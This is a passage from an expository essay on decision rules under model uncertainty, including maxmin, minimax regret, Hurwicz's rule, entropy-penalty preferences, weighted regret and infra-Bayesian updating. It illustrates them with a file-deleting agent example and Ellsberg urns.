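The maxmin agent now checks before deleting the files. The regrets are unchanged, because the wasted sum lowers the best achievable payoff by as much as it lowers the others. The maxmin agent checks if the wasted sum is between 1 and 26. If it is more than 26, the agent deletes the files without checking, although doing so is just as dangerous as before. If it is more than 30, every payoff under the safe model is lower than every payoff under the hazard, so the agent ignores the hazard.

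Past losses can matter, since a company close to bankruptcy should be more careful, and this is one defence of maxmin. But a further loss would hurt such a company more than usual, which would change the gaps between the payoffs in that column, whereas here only their level has changed.

Suppose every payoff possible under one model is lower than every payoff possible under another. Maxmin then ignores the better model, but Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's axioms don't justify this, because a rule that uses only the worst payoff among the good models also satisfies them all. Symmetry is the only axiom that compares payoffs across models, and it places no constraint on them when the two ranges don't overlap. With some overlap, maxmin is again the only rule that satisfies Milnor's axioms together with one more, certainty-independence. The proof for minimax regret also requires an overlap,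 even though the rule uses only payoff differences under each model.

### Axioms for credal sets

Milnor's agent knows nothing about how probable its models are. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986, published 1989) gave axioms for an agent that may have some information about these probabilities. They started from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer betting on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability distribution explains this, because it would have to give both red and black a probability below one half in the second urn. An agent that holds a credal set for the second urn, and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set, would behave this way.

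Their axioms, some of which use randomised mixtures of acts, are:

- **Weak order:** the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, then it still prefers f to g when f carries a small enough chance of h instead, and still prefers g to h when h carries a small enough chance of f.
- **Monotonicity:** if f is at least as good as g under every model, the agent ranks it at least as high.
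- **Uncertainty aversion:** if two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- **Certainty-independence:** mixing two acts, in the same proportion, with the same constant act doesn't change which one the agent prefers. A constant act has the same result under every model.
- **Non-degeneracy:** the agent isn't indifferent between all acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it uses maxmin over a credal set. The agent's preferences determine that set uniquely. The theorem doesn't show that the set contains the true distribution, so an agent can satisfy every axiom and still have a misspecified world model.

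The unusual axiom is certainty-independence, which covers only mixtures with a constant act, whereas the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom covers mixtures with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the standard axiom because it ignores hedging, where one act does well under the models in which another does badly. They also thought people can more easily picture a mixture with a constant act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

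The audit shows the difference. Suppose it is no longer something the agent can choose. Instead, the company will toss a coin, and if it lands heads the company will run the audit whatever the agent wants. If it lands tails, the agent's choice takes effect. The expected utilities before the toss are:

| Plan for tails | If safe | If hazard | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
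| Check first | −12 | 9.5 | −12 | 2 |
| Refuse | −15 | 10 | −15 | 5 |

Before the toss, a maxmin agent plans to proceed, because the possible audit hedges against the hazard and makes the safe model the worse one. After tails, that hedge is gone, so the agent refuses. A minimax regret agent plans to check and still checks after tails, because halving all its regrets doesn't change their order.

Stoye (2011) identified this axiom as the one that selects minimax regret over maxmin. Stoye's decision maker has several models that each give objective probabilities for outcomes, but has no probabilities for the models themselves. He also found that certainty-independence isn't crucial for characterising maxmin in this setting.

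Independence holds for minimax regret only if the whole menu changes together. In the coin example, all three plans carry the same chance of an audit, so their ranking stays the same. Adding the audit as a separate option changed the ranking because it enlarged the menu. In Halpern and Leung's comparison, maxmin expected utility satisfies menu independence but only certainty-independence, while minimax expected regret satisfies independence but only limited menu independence. An agent that satisfies both axioms in full, along with ordering, monotonicity and continuity, must maximise expected utility under a single prior. An agent with no credible prior therefore has to choose whether to give up full independence or full menu independence.

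Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats menu dependence as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity. An agent that minimises expected regret under one known distribution chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would, so irrelevant options can't affect its choices. Narrowing the credal set can also remove menu dependence. The audit is the best act only if the probability of the hazard exceeds 12/19 (about 63%). If the agent can rule out probabilities that high, and measures regret against the best act for someone who knew the probability, adding the audit to the menu doesn't change the regret of any other act.

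### The sure-thing principle

Independence is closely related to Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose an agent would prefer one act to another if it learned that an event had happened, and would like it at least as much as the other if it learned that the event hadn't. According to the principle, the agent should prefer the first act before it learns whether the event happened.

Another example of Ellsberg's shows how maxmin breaks this. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn, and the agent can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". Red or yellow wins with probability at least 1/3, and black or yellow wins with probability exactly 2/3, so a maxmin agent bets on black or yellow. If the agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow, and updates each distribution in its credal set separately, red has a probability of at least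 1/3 but black could have a probability of zero, so the agent wants to switch to the bet that includes red. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. The agent therefore starts with a bet that it would never strictly prefer after learning whether the ball was yellow.

Minimax regret also fails here. Before the news, the largest average regret under any of the distributions is 2/3 for the bet on red or yellow and 1/3 for the bet on black or yellow. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the largest average regret is 2/3 for the first bet and 1 for the second, because there may be no black balls. This agent also switches, from the second bet to the first.

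The rules do differ if neither bet pays on yellow. A maxmin agent then bets on red, so its choice depends on the yellow prize, even though that prize was the same for both bets. A minimax-regret agent bets on black, consistent with its earlier bet on "black or yellow".

Halpern and Leung show that part of the problem comes from how the agent updates. In the urn example, the news that the ball isn't yellow is more likely if there are many black balls, but updating each distribution separately doesn't account for this. They prove that if the agent instead weights each distribution by the probability it gave to the news, a version of the sure-thing principle holds for regret, provided the menu is adjusted to match.

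But an agent's earlier choices can also remove options. In one example, a diner is allergic to either MSG or basil but doesn't know which. All the dishes at an Italian restaurant contain basil. A Chinese restaurant serves stir-fry, which contains MSG, and plain rice, which is safe but dull. Before the diner sets out, ordering rice at the Chinese restaurant is the plan with the smallest maximum regret, 5. Once the diner arrives there, the Italian dishes are no longer available, and the maximum regret becomes 3 for the rice and 2 for the stir-fry, so the diner orders the stir-fry instead of the planned rice.

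A sophisticated diner would foresee this, choose only among plans they will actually carry out, and so go to the Italian restaurant. It isn't clear, though, whether the diner should still count the abandoned rice plan as part of the menu when calculating regret. Halpern and Leung call the general theory of such planning an open problem. They also cite a result by Epstein and Le Breton that almost any rule other than expected utility leads to inconsistent plans, so the inconsistency is not a reason to prefer maxmin. An agent can avoid it under either rule by choosing a whole policy at the start, if it can bind itself to that policy. These axioms don't settle whether either rule lets an agent learn.

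### Is menu dependence irrational?

Economists usually call row adjunction the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1954, Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because it violates this axiom. Manski quotes his argument in full. Chernoff supposes that the rule selects the third of four strategies, but would select the second if the fourth were unavailable. He felt that "an undesirable strategy" should not influence the choice among the others. Some later theorists agree. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, calls minimax regret "a non-starter" as a theory of rational decision for this reason alone.

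Manski replies that Chernoff relied on introspection and never explained why a reasonable rule must satisfy the axiom. He cites Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that such axioms aren't a sound basis for judging a rule unless the context of the decision is considered. Manski judges a violation of the axiom by whether it harms welfare, and he argues that it doesn't lead the agent to choose a dominated act. An act is dominated if another act is at least as good under every model and better under some. The dominating act's maximum regret is never larger than that of the act it dominates, so a unique minimax-regret choice can't be dominated. When acts tie, at least one of them is generally undominated.

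The proof is correct, but its standard is easy to meet. None of the four acts in the audit example dominates another, so the reply would defend proceeding or running the audit equally well. The proof also works for maxmin, so it gives no reason to prefer minimax regret.

The reply also covers only the acts on the menu. Checking with probability 9/10 and running the audit with probability 1/10 has an expected utility of 2.4 if the files are safe and 1.1 if there is a hazard, which is better than refusing under both models. So once the audit is available, refusing is never the best act, whatever the probability of the hazard, yet an agent that applies minimax regret without randomising still refuses. Randomising solves this part of the problem because the agent then uses the mixture of checking and auditing instead.

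A better defence of minimax regret is that the audit is relevant. With the audit available, the agent could gain 20 under the hazard, and someone who cares about falling short of what was possible has a reason to take that into account. The disagreement is over whether an agent should care about this. The audit doesn't change the results of checking or refusing, so if only those results matter, Chernoff is right.

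The objection is weaker for Manski's planner, who usually has a fixed menu of two medical treatments, than for an AI agent that finds its options by searching. If the file-deleting agent searches a little longer and discovers the audit, it switches from checking to refusing, even though it doesn't run the audit. Its choice therefore depends on how thoroughly it searched, and anyone who can add options to its menu can influence that choice.

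### How should an agent divide up its models?

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that every plausible rule depends on how the agent divides up the possible states of the world. Column duplication seems to count against Laplace's rule and in favour of the other three, but if he is right, the same objection applies to every plausible rule. He replaces strong domination with a stricter requirement, that one act must rank higher than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

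The proof starts with act A, which pays (2, 1) under two models, and act B, which pays (1, 2). By symmetry they are equally good. Now split the second model into two duplicates and add act C:

| Act | Model 1 | Model 2, first copy | Model 2, second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If duplicates don't matter, A and B are still equally good. C is B with its first and last payoffs swapped, so by symmetry B and C are equally good. If new acts never change the ranking of the others and preferences are transitive, A and C must also be equally good. But C is never worse than A and is better under the first copy of model 2, so by the stricter requirement C must rank higher than A.

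Maxmin avoids the contradiction by treating all three acts as equal, since each has a worst case of 1. It therefore violates the stricter requirement, and Gustafsson points out that Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret do too. This can be a serious fault, as in an example from Puppe and Schlag where two firms compete for one customer, who will pay up to 4 for a product that costs 1 to make. The firm with the lower price gets the sale. One firm must choose a whole-number price without knowing the other's. A price of 1 always earns nothing, while a price of 3 never loses money and earns up to 2. Under maxmin, prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally good, because each earns nothing in the worst case. Under minimax regret, the firm charges 3.

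A maxmin agent could break ties by rejecting dominated acts. In Gustafsson's example it would then prefer C to A, while still treating B as equal to both. Its preferences would no longer be fully transitive, but it would never choose a dominated act. This seems a smaller flaw than that of Laplace's rule, whose choices depend on how the designer happened to list the models, so Gustafsson's theorem isn't a complete defence of Laplace's rule.

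Ignoring duplicates has another drawback. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains a theorem that Hurwicz published in 1951 and later simplified with Kenneth Arrow. Suppose an agent's ranking is transitive, respects a weak form of dominance, and depends neither on which model gives which payoff nor on whether a model appears once or twice. The agent must then treat any two acts with the same best and worst payoffs as equally good. If the agent has a hundred models, an act that fails badly under ninety-nine of them ranks no lower than an act that fails equally badly under one, as long as their best payoffs are the same. The theorem doesn't apply to minimax regret, whose rankings depend on which other acts are available, but minimax regret also ignores how many models produce an act's largest regret.

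An agent that cares how many models count against an act therefore needs a principled way to count models. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as different only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. He concedes that this would probably produce a huge number of states, because almost any split makes a difference to some possible act. Considering only the available acts would keep the number down, but adding a new act could then change how the agent divides the states, and so change its ranking of the old acts.

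## Which other rules have been proposed?

Most of the rival rules keep the structure of maxmin or minimax regret and add numbers that the designer has to choose. Hurwicz's rule adds a number that makes maxmin less pessimistic. Penalty rules add one that protects the agent against errors outside its credal set. Weighted regret adds a weight for each model, so that evidence can count against some models more than others. In the file-deleting example, whether the agent proceeds, checks or refuses depends on these numbers, so it matters whether anyone can justify them.

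### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his rule in 1951 for decisions in which the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. Let a be a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight on the worst case:

- Hurwicz's rule: choose the act that maximises a × (worst payoff) + (1 − a) × (best payoff).

With a = 1 the rule is maxmin, and with a = 0 the agent considers only the best case. In the file-deleting example, proceeding scores 10 − 30a, checking scores 6 − 7a and refusing scores 0. The agent therefore proceeds if a is below 4/23 (about 17%), checks if a is between 4/23 and 6/7 (about 86%), and refuses if a is higher.

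An expected-utility maximiser has the same thresholds for the probability of the hazard, because proceeding and checking both have their worst payoff under the hazard. But the audit shows that a is not a probability. The audit loses 30 if the files are safe and gains 20 if there is a hazard, so it scores 20 − 50a. If the audit is available, the agent runs it whenever a is below 14/43 (about 33%). At a = 0.1, the agent values proceeding as if the hazard had a 10% chance and the audit as if the hazard had a 90% chance. A designer who chose a low a to make the agent get on with the job would find that it runs the audit instead, which takes the server offline.

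*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains that Hurwicz cared less about this particular formula than about the whole class of rules that use only an act's best and worst payoffs, including rules whose weights change with the size of those payoffs. His theorem that certain plausible axioms lead to this class has a short proof. Suppose one act pays −20 under model A and 10 under model B, and another pays 10 under A and −20 under B. If labels don't matter, the two acts are equally good. If A is then split into two copies and duplicates don't matter either, an act that pays −20 under two of the three models is as good as one that pays −20 under only one. Any act with a worst payoff of −20, a best payoff of 10 and something in between under the third model must rank between those two, so it is equally good.

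The essay favours Hurwicz's approach but criticises it as too restrictive because it ignores everything between the best and worst cases. A commenter replied that this is to be expected, because an agent that refuses to give its models probabilities has no principled way to weight the cases in the middle. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 2011) offers its conditions as a possible characterisation of complete ignorance. Few AI agents are completely ignorant, since most have some record of which models have predicted well.

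An agent with some information can apply the rule to a credal set, using each act's lowest and highest expected utility. The value of a matters less when the credal set is narrower. If the probability of the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.3, proceeding has an expected utility between 1 and 7, and checking has one between 3.9 and 5.3. The agent then proceeds if a is below about 37% and checks otherwise, but never refuses.

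Because a describes an attitude, no observation of files or servers could show that it should be 0.3 rather than 0.6. The people who would bear the loss are best placed to choose it. A designer could ask the company what guaranteed payoff it would accept in place of an act whose payoff is 0 at worst and 1 at best, with unknown odds. That payoff equals 1 − a. But people's answers may imply a different a when the stakes are higher, and the rule allows only one value.

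### Hurwicz's rule as maxmin with different beliefs

Vanessa Kosoy has observed that Hurwicz's rule reduces to maxmin on a different credal set. The construction has three steps:

1. Find the act that Hurwicz's rule chooses with the original credal set.
2. Find the distribution in that set under which this act does best.
3. Mix every distribution in the set with this favourable one, giving weight a to the original and 1 − a to the favourable one.

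For example, suppose a = 0.2 and the agent allows every probability of the hazard from 0 to 1. Under Hurwicz's rule the agent checks, because checking scores 4.6 and proceeding scores 4. Checking has its highest expected utility when the hazard has probability 0, so the new credal set runs from 0 to 0.2. Over that set, the lowest expected utility is 4.6 for checking and 4 for proceeding, so a maxmin agent also checks.

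This works in general because an act's worst case over the new set is a times its original worst case, plus 1 − a times its expected utility under the favourable distribution. This sum is at most the act's Hurwicz score, and it equals the Hurwicz score for the act chosen in step 1, so no other act can do better under maxmin. Any act that ties with the chosen act under maxmin must also be optimal under Hurwicz's rule, but an act that ties with it under Hurwicz's rule may not be optimal under maxmin.

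Kosoy is mainly interested in how this affects a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The favourable distribution depends on the agent's utility function. If that function is simple and a isn't too small, the new beliefs are still a similar simplicity prior, so the two rules differ little. If the utility function needs a long description, the new prior is noticeably biased. As a approaches 0, the set narrows towards a single distribution, and at 0 the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

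So some of the complaint that maxmin is too pessimistic is about the credal set, which a designer could change without changing the rule. But the reduction doesn't give the designer a way to find the right set, because step 1 requires knowing what Hurwicz's rule would choose. The new set also depends on which options are available. With the audit available and a = 0.2, Hurwicz's rule chooses the audit, which does best when the hazard is certain. The new set then runs from 0.8 to 1 instead of from 0 to 0.2, though the agent has learned nothing about the files, so it would be odd to call the set the agent's beliefs. Kosoy presents the reduction only as a translation for someone who already accepts Hurwicz's rule, not as a justification of it.

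### Penalising distance from the agent's models

Suppose the agent's evidence puts the probability of the hazard between 0 and 0.1. Under maxmin over this credal set, the worst-case expected value is 7 for proceeding and 5.3 for checking, so the agent proceeds. If the evidence was misleading and the true probability is 0.5, proceeding loses 5 on average, while checking would have gained 2.5. Maxmin protects the agent only against probabilities in the set.

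Hansen and Sargent address this with a method from robust control, a branch of engineering that deals with systems whose shocks may not follow the simple distributions that designers usually assume. Their multiplier preferences start from one model q but let an adversary replace it with any other distribution p, at a price:

- multiplier preferences: value of an act = min over p of [expected utility under p + λ × R(p, q)].

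Here R(p, q) is the relative entropy of p from q, and λ is the penalty per unit of relative entropy. A low λ means that the agent has little trust in its model, because large departures from the model add only a small penalty. The minimum equals −λ × ln(average of e^(−u/λ) under q), where u is the act's utility. The adversary reaches it by multiplying the probability of each outcome under q by e^(−u/λ) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, which makes bad outcomes more likely.

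Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues extend this to an agent with a whole set of models. They calculate the value for each model in the set and take the lowest. They call the models in the set "structured" and describe the remaining distributions as a "protective belt" around them. With λ = 10 and the credal set from 0 to 0.1, the results are:

| Act | Lowest expected utility in the set | Hazard probability the adversary picks | Expected utility at that probability | Penalty | Value |
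|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 7 | 69% | −10.7 | 10.0 | −0.7 |
| Check first | 5.3 | 18% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Refuse | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent now checks. If it proceeds, a hazard would do great harm, so the adversary accepts the penalty for a large departure from the models. Checking limits the harm, so a large departure isn't worth the penalty. With λ = 10, the agent proceeds only if every model in its credal set puts the probability of a hazard below about 2.8%, compared with 17% under plain maxmin.

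The agent proceeds if λ is above about 30, checks if λ is between about 0.43 and 30, and refuses if λ is lower. The rule becomes maxmin over the credal set as λ grows without limit, and maxmin over the original table, where the agent assumes the worst outcome of every act, as λ approaches zero. The wide range for checking is reassuring because a designer who can't say whether λ should be 5 or 20 gets the same act either way.

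An agent that doubts its models can also still rely on what they agree on. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, with penalties of this kind, if one event is at least as likely as another under every model, the agent is willing to bet on it when both bets offer the same prize. The file-deleting agent would still rather bet that the files are safe than that they aren't.

This approach differs from widening the credal set because the agent's caution depends on the stakes. If every payoff were a tenth as large, the adversary would raise the probability of the hazard only to 13% when the agent considers proceeding, and the agent would proceed. That seems sensible, since a model good enough for deleting temporary files may not be good enough for deleting a company's records.

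This rule leads to inconsistent plans, though. Suppose the job has a known 10% chance of going ahead, and the payoff is 0 if the company cancels it. Before learning whether the job will go ahead, the agent faces payoffs a tenth as large and plans to proceed without checking. If the job goes ahead, the agent faces the full payoffs and checks. The agent therefore violates certainty-independence. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues argue that a rule of this kind has to give up that axiom, because keeping it would make the agent neutral towards misspecification again.

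A more serious limit is that relative entropy is infinite when p gives positive probability to an event to which q gives zero. If every model in the set assigns zero probability to deleting the files affecting the payroll system, the agent will ignore that possibility whatever the value of λ. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make this an axiom: the agent must be indifferent between two acts if they are certain to have the same results under every structured model. The protective belt therefore covers wrong probabilities for outcomes the agent has thought of, but not outcomes missing from all its models.

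The formula for the penalty is also a choice. Hansen and Sargent note that the standard axioms for preferences of this type don't determine it. One alternative to relative entropy is the Gini index, which is half the average squared difference between the ratio of the two probabilities and one. Under this penalty, each act in the example is worth its expected utility minus the variance of its utility divided by 2λ. With λ = 10, proceeding is worth about 2.95 and checking about 5.08, so the agent still checks. If checking were unavailable, the agent would proceed under the Gini penalty but refuse under relative entropy.

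Data can help to justify λ, because relative entropy measures how quickly observations expose an error. A hazard rate of 69% where the model says 10% has a relative entropy of about 1 per job, so a record of a dozen similar jobs would almost certainly reveal it. A designer whose record showed no such error could defend a higher λ, but only by assuming that the model's errors will stay the same. In their version for repeated decisions, Hansen and Sargent assume the agent can't learn about misspecification, because future departures from the model may differ from past ones. For example, someone might start putting important records in folders that had always held temporary files. The designer could instead let λ change with the model's performance. However, Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, find that this can trap the agent in cycles unless the agent also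 penalises complex models.

### Weighted regret

Penalty rules soften the edge of the credal set from the outside. Halpern and Leung soften it from the inside by letting some members count for less. They object that a plain set puts a sharp boundary between possible and impossible distributions. Their rule, minimax weighted expected regret, gives each model a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one model at 1:

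- weighted regret: choose a to minimise [max over m of w(m) × regret(a, m)].

With a credal set, the agent uses the expected regret under each distribution instead. The rule reduces to minimax expected regret if every weight is 1, and to expected-utility maximisation if the agent has only one distribution.

In the file-deleting example, if the safe model has weight 1 and the hazard has weight w, the largest weighted regret is 20w for proceeding, 4 for checking and 10 for refusing. The agent therefore proceeds if w is below 0.2 and otherwise checks. It refuses only if the hazard has weight 1 and the safe model has a weight below 0.1. When the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, these thresholds correspond to hazard probabilities of 17% for checking and 91% for refusing. An expected-utility maximiser has similar thresholds, with 86% for refusing.

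The resemblance ends when there are more models, because the agent considers only the largest weighted regret and doesn't add them up. Suppose there are ten hazards, each with weight 0.1 and the same payoffs as before. Proceeding has a largest weighted regret of only 2, so the agent proceeds. A Bayesian who rescaled the same weights into probabilities would see a 50% chance that one of the hazards is real, and would check. Weighted regret is therefore dangerous if the ten hazards are separate ways for the job to go wrong.

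After each observation, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, then rescales them so that the largest is 1. Suppose a scan of the folder is sure to find nothing if the files are safe and has a 40% chance of finding nothing if there is a hazard. If the weights start equal, w falls to 0.4 after one clean scan, and the agent still checks. A second, independent clean scan lowers w to 0.16, and the agent proceeds. An agent that applied unweighted minimax regret after the scans would still count a regret of 20 under the hazard, however many scans came back clean. It could avoid this by choosing a whole policy before the scans, as in Savage's ladder example, but an agent using weighted regret doesn't need to plan ahead in this way.

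Halpern and Leung's cupcake robot shows the same effect. A passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of those 100 being intact is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of "ten broken" falls to about 0.39. The weighted regret is then about 3,900 for continuing and 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues.

The weights are the easiest numbers in these rules to justify, because a designer can start with every weight at 1 and update them as data arrive. But Halpern and Leung stress that this updating is appropriate only if the process that generates the observations is stable, and even then it doesn't protect against misspecification. As data accumulate, the weights concentrate on the models closest to the true process, just as a Bayesian posterior does.

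The two can agree closely, as in the slot machine example. The safe arm pays 0.7, so playing the risky arm has a regret of 0.4 if its success rate is 0.3, and playing the safe arm has a regret of 0.1 if that rate is 0.8. The agent prefers the risky arm once the weight of the 0.3 model falls below a quarter of the 0.8 model's. The Bayesian agent with even prior odds has the same 4-to-1 threshold, so both agents make the same mistake forever. By contrast, an agent with multiplier preferences that had settled on the 0.8 model but fully trusted the safe arm would play the safe arm for any λ below about 0.96. It would do so even if the 0.8 model were correct, and would then lose 0.1 a round.

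### Maximin safety

Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, propose a counterpart to minimax regret that compares each act with the worst available act instead of the best. An act's safety under a model is its utility minus the lowest utility available under that model. The agent chooses the act whose smallest safety across the models is largest. In the file-deleting example, the agent chooses checking, which has a smallest safety of 6. Proceeding and refusing each have a smallest safety of 0, because each is the worst act under one of the models.

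The rule is partly meant to explain the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. In one experiment Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of people offered $6 or a good pen took the pen. When a second group could also choose an uglier pen, 46% took the good one. Gulko and Leung also argue that safety is a reasonable goal when relative performance matters, as it does for hunters running from a bear, who only have to outrun the slowest of their group.

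An agent deleting files has no such reason to compare its options with the worst one. Suppose it could also delete the files and their backups, with a payoff of 5 if the files are safe and −50 if there is a hazard. This option is worse than proceeding under both models, so adding it would change nothing under minimax regret. Under maximin safety, it raises the smallest safety of proceeding to 10 and leaves that of checking at 6, so the agent deletes the files without checking. The designer doesn't have to supply a number for this rule, but anyone who can add a reckless option to the menu can make the agent more reckless.

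## How does an infra-Bayesian agent use maxmin?

Infra-Bayesianism uses maxmin for only part of an agent's uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over several hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but each hypothesis is a credal set instead of a single distribution. The agent assumes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages over the hypotheses. It also needs a different update rule, because a maxmin agent that updates in the usual way can abandon its plan when it learns something new.

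### Averaging over hypotheses

Kosoy outlined the calculation on AXRP. It has four steps:

1. Each hypothesis makes a partial claim about the world. Its credal set contains every distribution that agrees with the claim.
2. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability.
3. For each policy, the agent finds the lowest expected utility within each hypothesis.
4. The agent averages these minimums, weighted by the prior, and follows the policy with the highest average.

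For example, the file-deleting agent might have two hypotheses, "routine" with a prior probability of 0.9 and "open" with a prior probability of 0.1. Under the routine hypothesis, the probability of a hazard is at most 0.1. Under the open hypothesis, it can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Act | Worst case if routine | Worst case if open | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 7 | −20 | 4.3 |
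| Check first | 5.3 | −1 | 4.67 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent checks. If it pooled the two hypotheses' distributions without weights, the set would include every probability from 0 to 1, and the agent would refuse. Aryal and colleagues call the weighted combination a classical mixture and the pooled one a Knightian mixture. Their software lets a designer nest one inside the other.

The weighted average also amounts to maxmin over a single credal set, which contains every prior-weighted average of one distribution from each hypothesis. In this case the probability of a hazard is at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. A small weight on the open hypothesis therefore makes the agent somewhat more cautious, but doesn't make it refuse. The agent proceeds if that weight is below about 8%, checks if it is between 8% and 84%, and refuses if it is higher.

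Kosoy uses this to answer a common complaint about worst-case reasoning. In the worst case, a person will have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses a policy on that assumption. Kosoy replied that one of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this hypothesis will plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about things it doesn't know and can't learn.

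Hypotheses under which the agent's choice makes no difference don't affect how it ranks its acts. Suppose the agent gives a 5% probability to a fire that will destroy the server tonight, with a payoff of −100 whatever the agent does. The fire lowers every act's average by 5, so their order stays the same. In a pooled set, every act would instead have the same worst case of −100, and the agent would have no reason to prefer checking the files to deleting them all immediately.

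But what the agent can learn depends on its hypotheses. If its only hypothesis were the open one, and that hypothesis allowed the probability of a hazard to change from job to job, a thousand harmless jobs in a row wouldn't make the agent less cautious. So Kosoy's reply works only if the designer has included a true hypothesis that limits the danger.

### Choosing a whole policy

The agent compares policies rather than single acts, so it can plan how to use evidence. Suppose it can first run the scan from the earlier example, which never gives a false alarm but misses a hazard 40% of the time. One policy is to proceed after a clean scan and refuse after an alarm. Its worst case is 8.2 under the routine hypothesis and −8 under the open one, for a weighted average of 6.58. Checking after a clean scan averages only 4.78, and ignoring the scan and always checking averages 4.67. The agent therefore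 proceeds if the scan is clean and refuses if it gives an alarm. If it had only the open hypothesis, it would refuse even after a clean scan, like the maxmin owner of Savage's ladder.

An agent that chooses its whole policy at the start and sticks to it doesn't need an update rule. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, can therefore explain much of the theory with credal sets alone. But listing every policy is rarely practical. With two acts and two possible observations per round, a policy for ten rounds has to specify an act for each of 1,023 situations, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ policies. In practice, an agent has to make at least some decisions as it goes, and it needs an update rule that doesn't undo its earlier plans.

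### Why ordinary updating fails

Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows the problem. A maxmin agent that updates each distribution separately first bets on "black or yellow", then wants to switch to "red or yellow" when it learns that the drawn ball isn't yellow.

If the agent starts with "black or yellow" and switches to red on hearing that the ball isn't yellow, it wins in exactly the same cases as if it had bet on "red or yellow". Switching therefore lowers its guaranteed probability of winning from 2/3 to 1/3.

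Updating each distribution separately discards two pieces of information. One is the probability each distribution gave the news, which Halpern and Leung's weights also track. The other is how the bet would have done if the ball had been yellow. The original bet was safe because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. Once the agent ignores the yellow case, having fewer black balls seems only to hurt the bet.

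### Affine measures

Infra-Bayesian agents keep both pieces of information by using affine measures instead of ordinary distributions. An affine measure has three parts: a probability distribution m, a scale λ and an offset b. It values a policy as follows:

- value = λ × (expected utility under m) + b.

At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. When the agent learns that an event has happened, it updates each affine measure in two steps:

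- It multiplies λ by the probability that m gave to the event, and updates m by Bayes' rule.
- It adds to b the expected utility from the cases that the news has ruled out, weighted by their old probabilities and the old scale.

The agent then values each policy by its lowest value over the whole set of affine measures. Kosoy and Appel call such a set an infradistribution. After the news that the ball isn't yellow, the urn gives these values for a bet that pays 1 if it wins:

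| Yellow balls | Scale | Probability of red now | Probability of black now | Offset | Value of "red or yellow" | Value of "black or yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The lowest values are 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow", the same as before the news, so the agent keeps its bet. If the agent used the scale but no offset, the bet on red would be worth 1/3 in every row and the bet on black would be worth 0 in the last row, so the agent would still switch.

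A final step rescales the set so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. This step changes nothing in this example. If the set contains only one affine measure, the same scale and offset apply to every remaining option, so they cannot affect the ranking, and the update is the same as Bayes' rule.

Kosoy has acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. In Kosoy's view, infra-Bayesianism is new mainly because it uses such beliefs in the theory of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards.

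### What the agent gives up

The drawback of this rule is that the agent's choice can depend on something that didn't happen. A maxmin agent's choice before the draw already depended on the prize for yellow, and under this rule it still does after the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. The agent chooses black if a yellow ball would have paid 1, and red if it would have paid nothing, because the offsets are then all zero. The choice switches from red to black at a yellow prize of 1/2.

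*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) opens with the same pair of problems, using an urn of 120 balls. In *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) give updating algorithms for maxmin agents that keep to their plans. They note that such updating has to depend on which payoffs were available, which plan was best beforehand, or both.

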